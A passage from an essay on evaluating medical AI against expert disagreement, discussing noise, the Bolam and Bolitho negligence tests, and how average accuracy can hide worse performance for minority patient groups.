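Another reply is that the methods for reducing variation can cause problems of their own. In the 1980s, the United States introduced sentencing guidelines to make judges more consistent. Stith and Cabranes, in *Fear of Judging* (1998), objected that the guidelines kept judges from fitting sentences to individual defendants and shifted much of the power to prosecutors, whose choice of charges now mattered more. Kahneman and his co-authors accept part of this objection, agreeing that removing all noise would cost too much and that some methods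 of reducing it are too rigid.

The second reply is more persuasive in court or in a dispute about a hateful post than in radiology. Judges may reasonably give different weight to a defendant's childhood, but when two radiologists disagree about whether a scan shows a fracture, the disagreement does not come from different ways of respecting the patient's individuality.

If variation is unfair in itself, that counts in favour of some AIs. Lenskjold and colleagues note that their software gives the same radiograph the same result on day one and day 100. Someone concerned only with noise should prefer it to a group of radiologists with the same total error. But for the same total error, less noise means more bias, so the software's errors would be more predictable and more alike from patient to patient. Similarly, replacing the asylum judges with a program that rejected everyone would remove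 the variation between judges, but it would also reject every applicant with a valid claim.

### A responsible body of opinion

English law also uses expert disagreement as a baseline when judging doctors. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a patient suffered severe injuries during electroconvulsive therapy because the staff had neither given him a relaxant drug nor held him down. Doctors disagreed about whether to take these precautions, and the hospital was not liable. Under the Bolam test, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice as proper.

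*Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) limited this protection. A child died after a doctor failed to insert a breathing tube. The doctor's side won again, but the House of Lords held that the supporting opinion must have a logical basis. If it doesn't, a court can find a doctor negligent even though other doctors would have done the same. Berz notes that courts have since been willing to reject a decision not to refer a patient as logically indefensible, even when serious harm was unlikely.

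The Bolam test is applied to a doctor's conduct, whereas an interchangeability test compares answers. A doctor who reaches a common answer by guessing may be negligent, and one who takes proper care but gets it wrong may not be. Bolam also doesn't measure how widely doctors differ, since the support of a single responsible school of thought can be enough for a defence. Interchangeability tests have no equivalent of Bolitho, which allows a court to ask whether a common practice makes sense. If every radiologist on a panel ignores the same warning sign, an AI that ignores it can pass.

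The Bolam test is hard to apply to the AI's own answers. Counsel gives the example of an AI recommending a combination of cancer drugs that leading oncologists would find counterintuitive. No body of opinion supports the advice, so it would fail the test even if it were right, much as a perfect AI can fail a comparison with biased dietitians. Asking whether the advice is logical may not help, because people may not be able to understand the AI's reasons.

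Lawyers instead mostly apply the test to the doctor who uses the AI. According to Clyde & Co, the taskforce expects courts to ask what a reasonable professional would have done with the tool, and whether the doctor understood it and checked its output. A radiologist could even be negligent for not using an AI that is good at finding tumours, if the refusal doesn't stand up to logical analysis. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) reports the taskforce's overall view that existing English law is sufficient.

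Berz argues that a duty to use an AI requires more than better average performance. The tool should also have regulatory approval and endorsement from a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), and doctors should have enough information to judge when it applies. An AI that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform the doctor in court, and its advantage may not hold for the particular patient.

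That is a sensible limit on blaming an individual doctor, but it is less convincing as a guide for a hospital choosing a system for thousands of future patients. The hospital doesn't know which doctor each patient would otherwise see, so averages matter a great deal to its decision. Berz's demand for explanations is also open to dispute. Kempt and colleagues point out that regulators approve drugs based on their measured benefits and side effects, and suggest that regulators could certify an accurate AI without a detailed account of how it works. Berz replies, in effect, that drug trials follow clear standards that AI testing still lacks.

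### Who bears the errors

Berz's other objection to averages is that they can hide harm to a minority. Berz offers this as an argument and doesn't measure it, but the arithmetic is easy to show. Suppose 1,000 patients have a disease, and 100 of them belong to a group that was rare in the AI's training data:

| Who reads the scans | Missed among the 900 | Missed among the 100 | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
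| Radiologists | 90 (10%) | 10 (10%) | 100 |
| An AI with the same average | 70 (8%) | 30 (30%) | 100 |
| A more accurate AI | 54 (6%) | 30 (30%) | 84 |
| The more accurate AI for the 900, radiologists for the 100 | 54 (6%) | 10 (10%) | 64 |

The first AI matches the radiologists exactly overall, but it misses three times as many cases in the smaller group. The second AI is better overall and just as bad for that group. Choosing it over the radiologists would prevent 36 missed diagnoses in the majority but cause 20 more in the minority. Someone who cares only about the total would accept that, but Berz would not, because it sacrifices "the few" for "the many".

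The last row avoids the dilemma only if the hospital knows about the difference, which a small study could fail to detect. With only 10 patients from the minority, there is a 15% chance that the AI would miss no more than one of them and seem as good as the radiologists.

The law may give developers little reason to test an AI on every patient group. Berz argues that, under a 2015 Supreme Court decision on informed consent, doctors may have to warn patients if an AI is known to work less well for their group. If nobody has tested the AI on that group, the duty may not arise, so a developer who skips the test has less to disclose. A regulator could remove this advantage by treating the AI as unapproved for any group it hasn't been tested on.

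Comparing the AI with experts separately for each group would catch both AIs in the table. But it assumes that the experts serve every group equally well, and sometimes they don't. Radiologists' grades for knee arthritis left much of Black patients' pain unexplained, so an AI that matched those grades in every group would have left it unexplained too.
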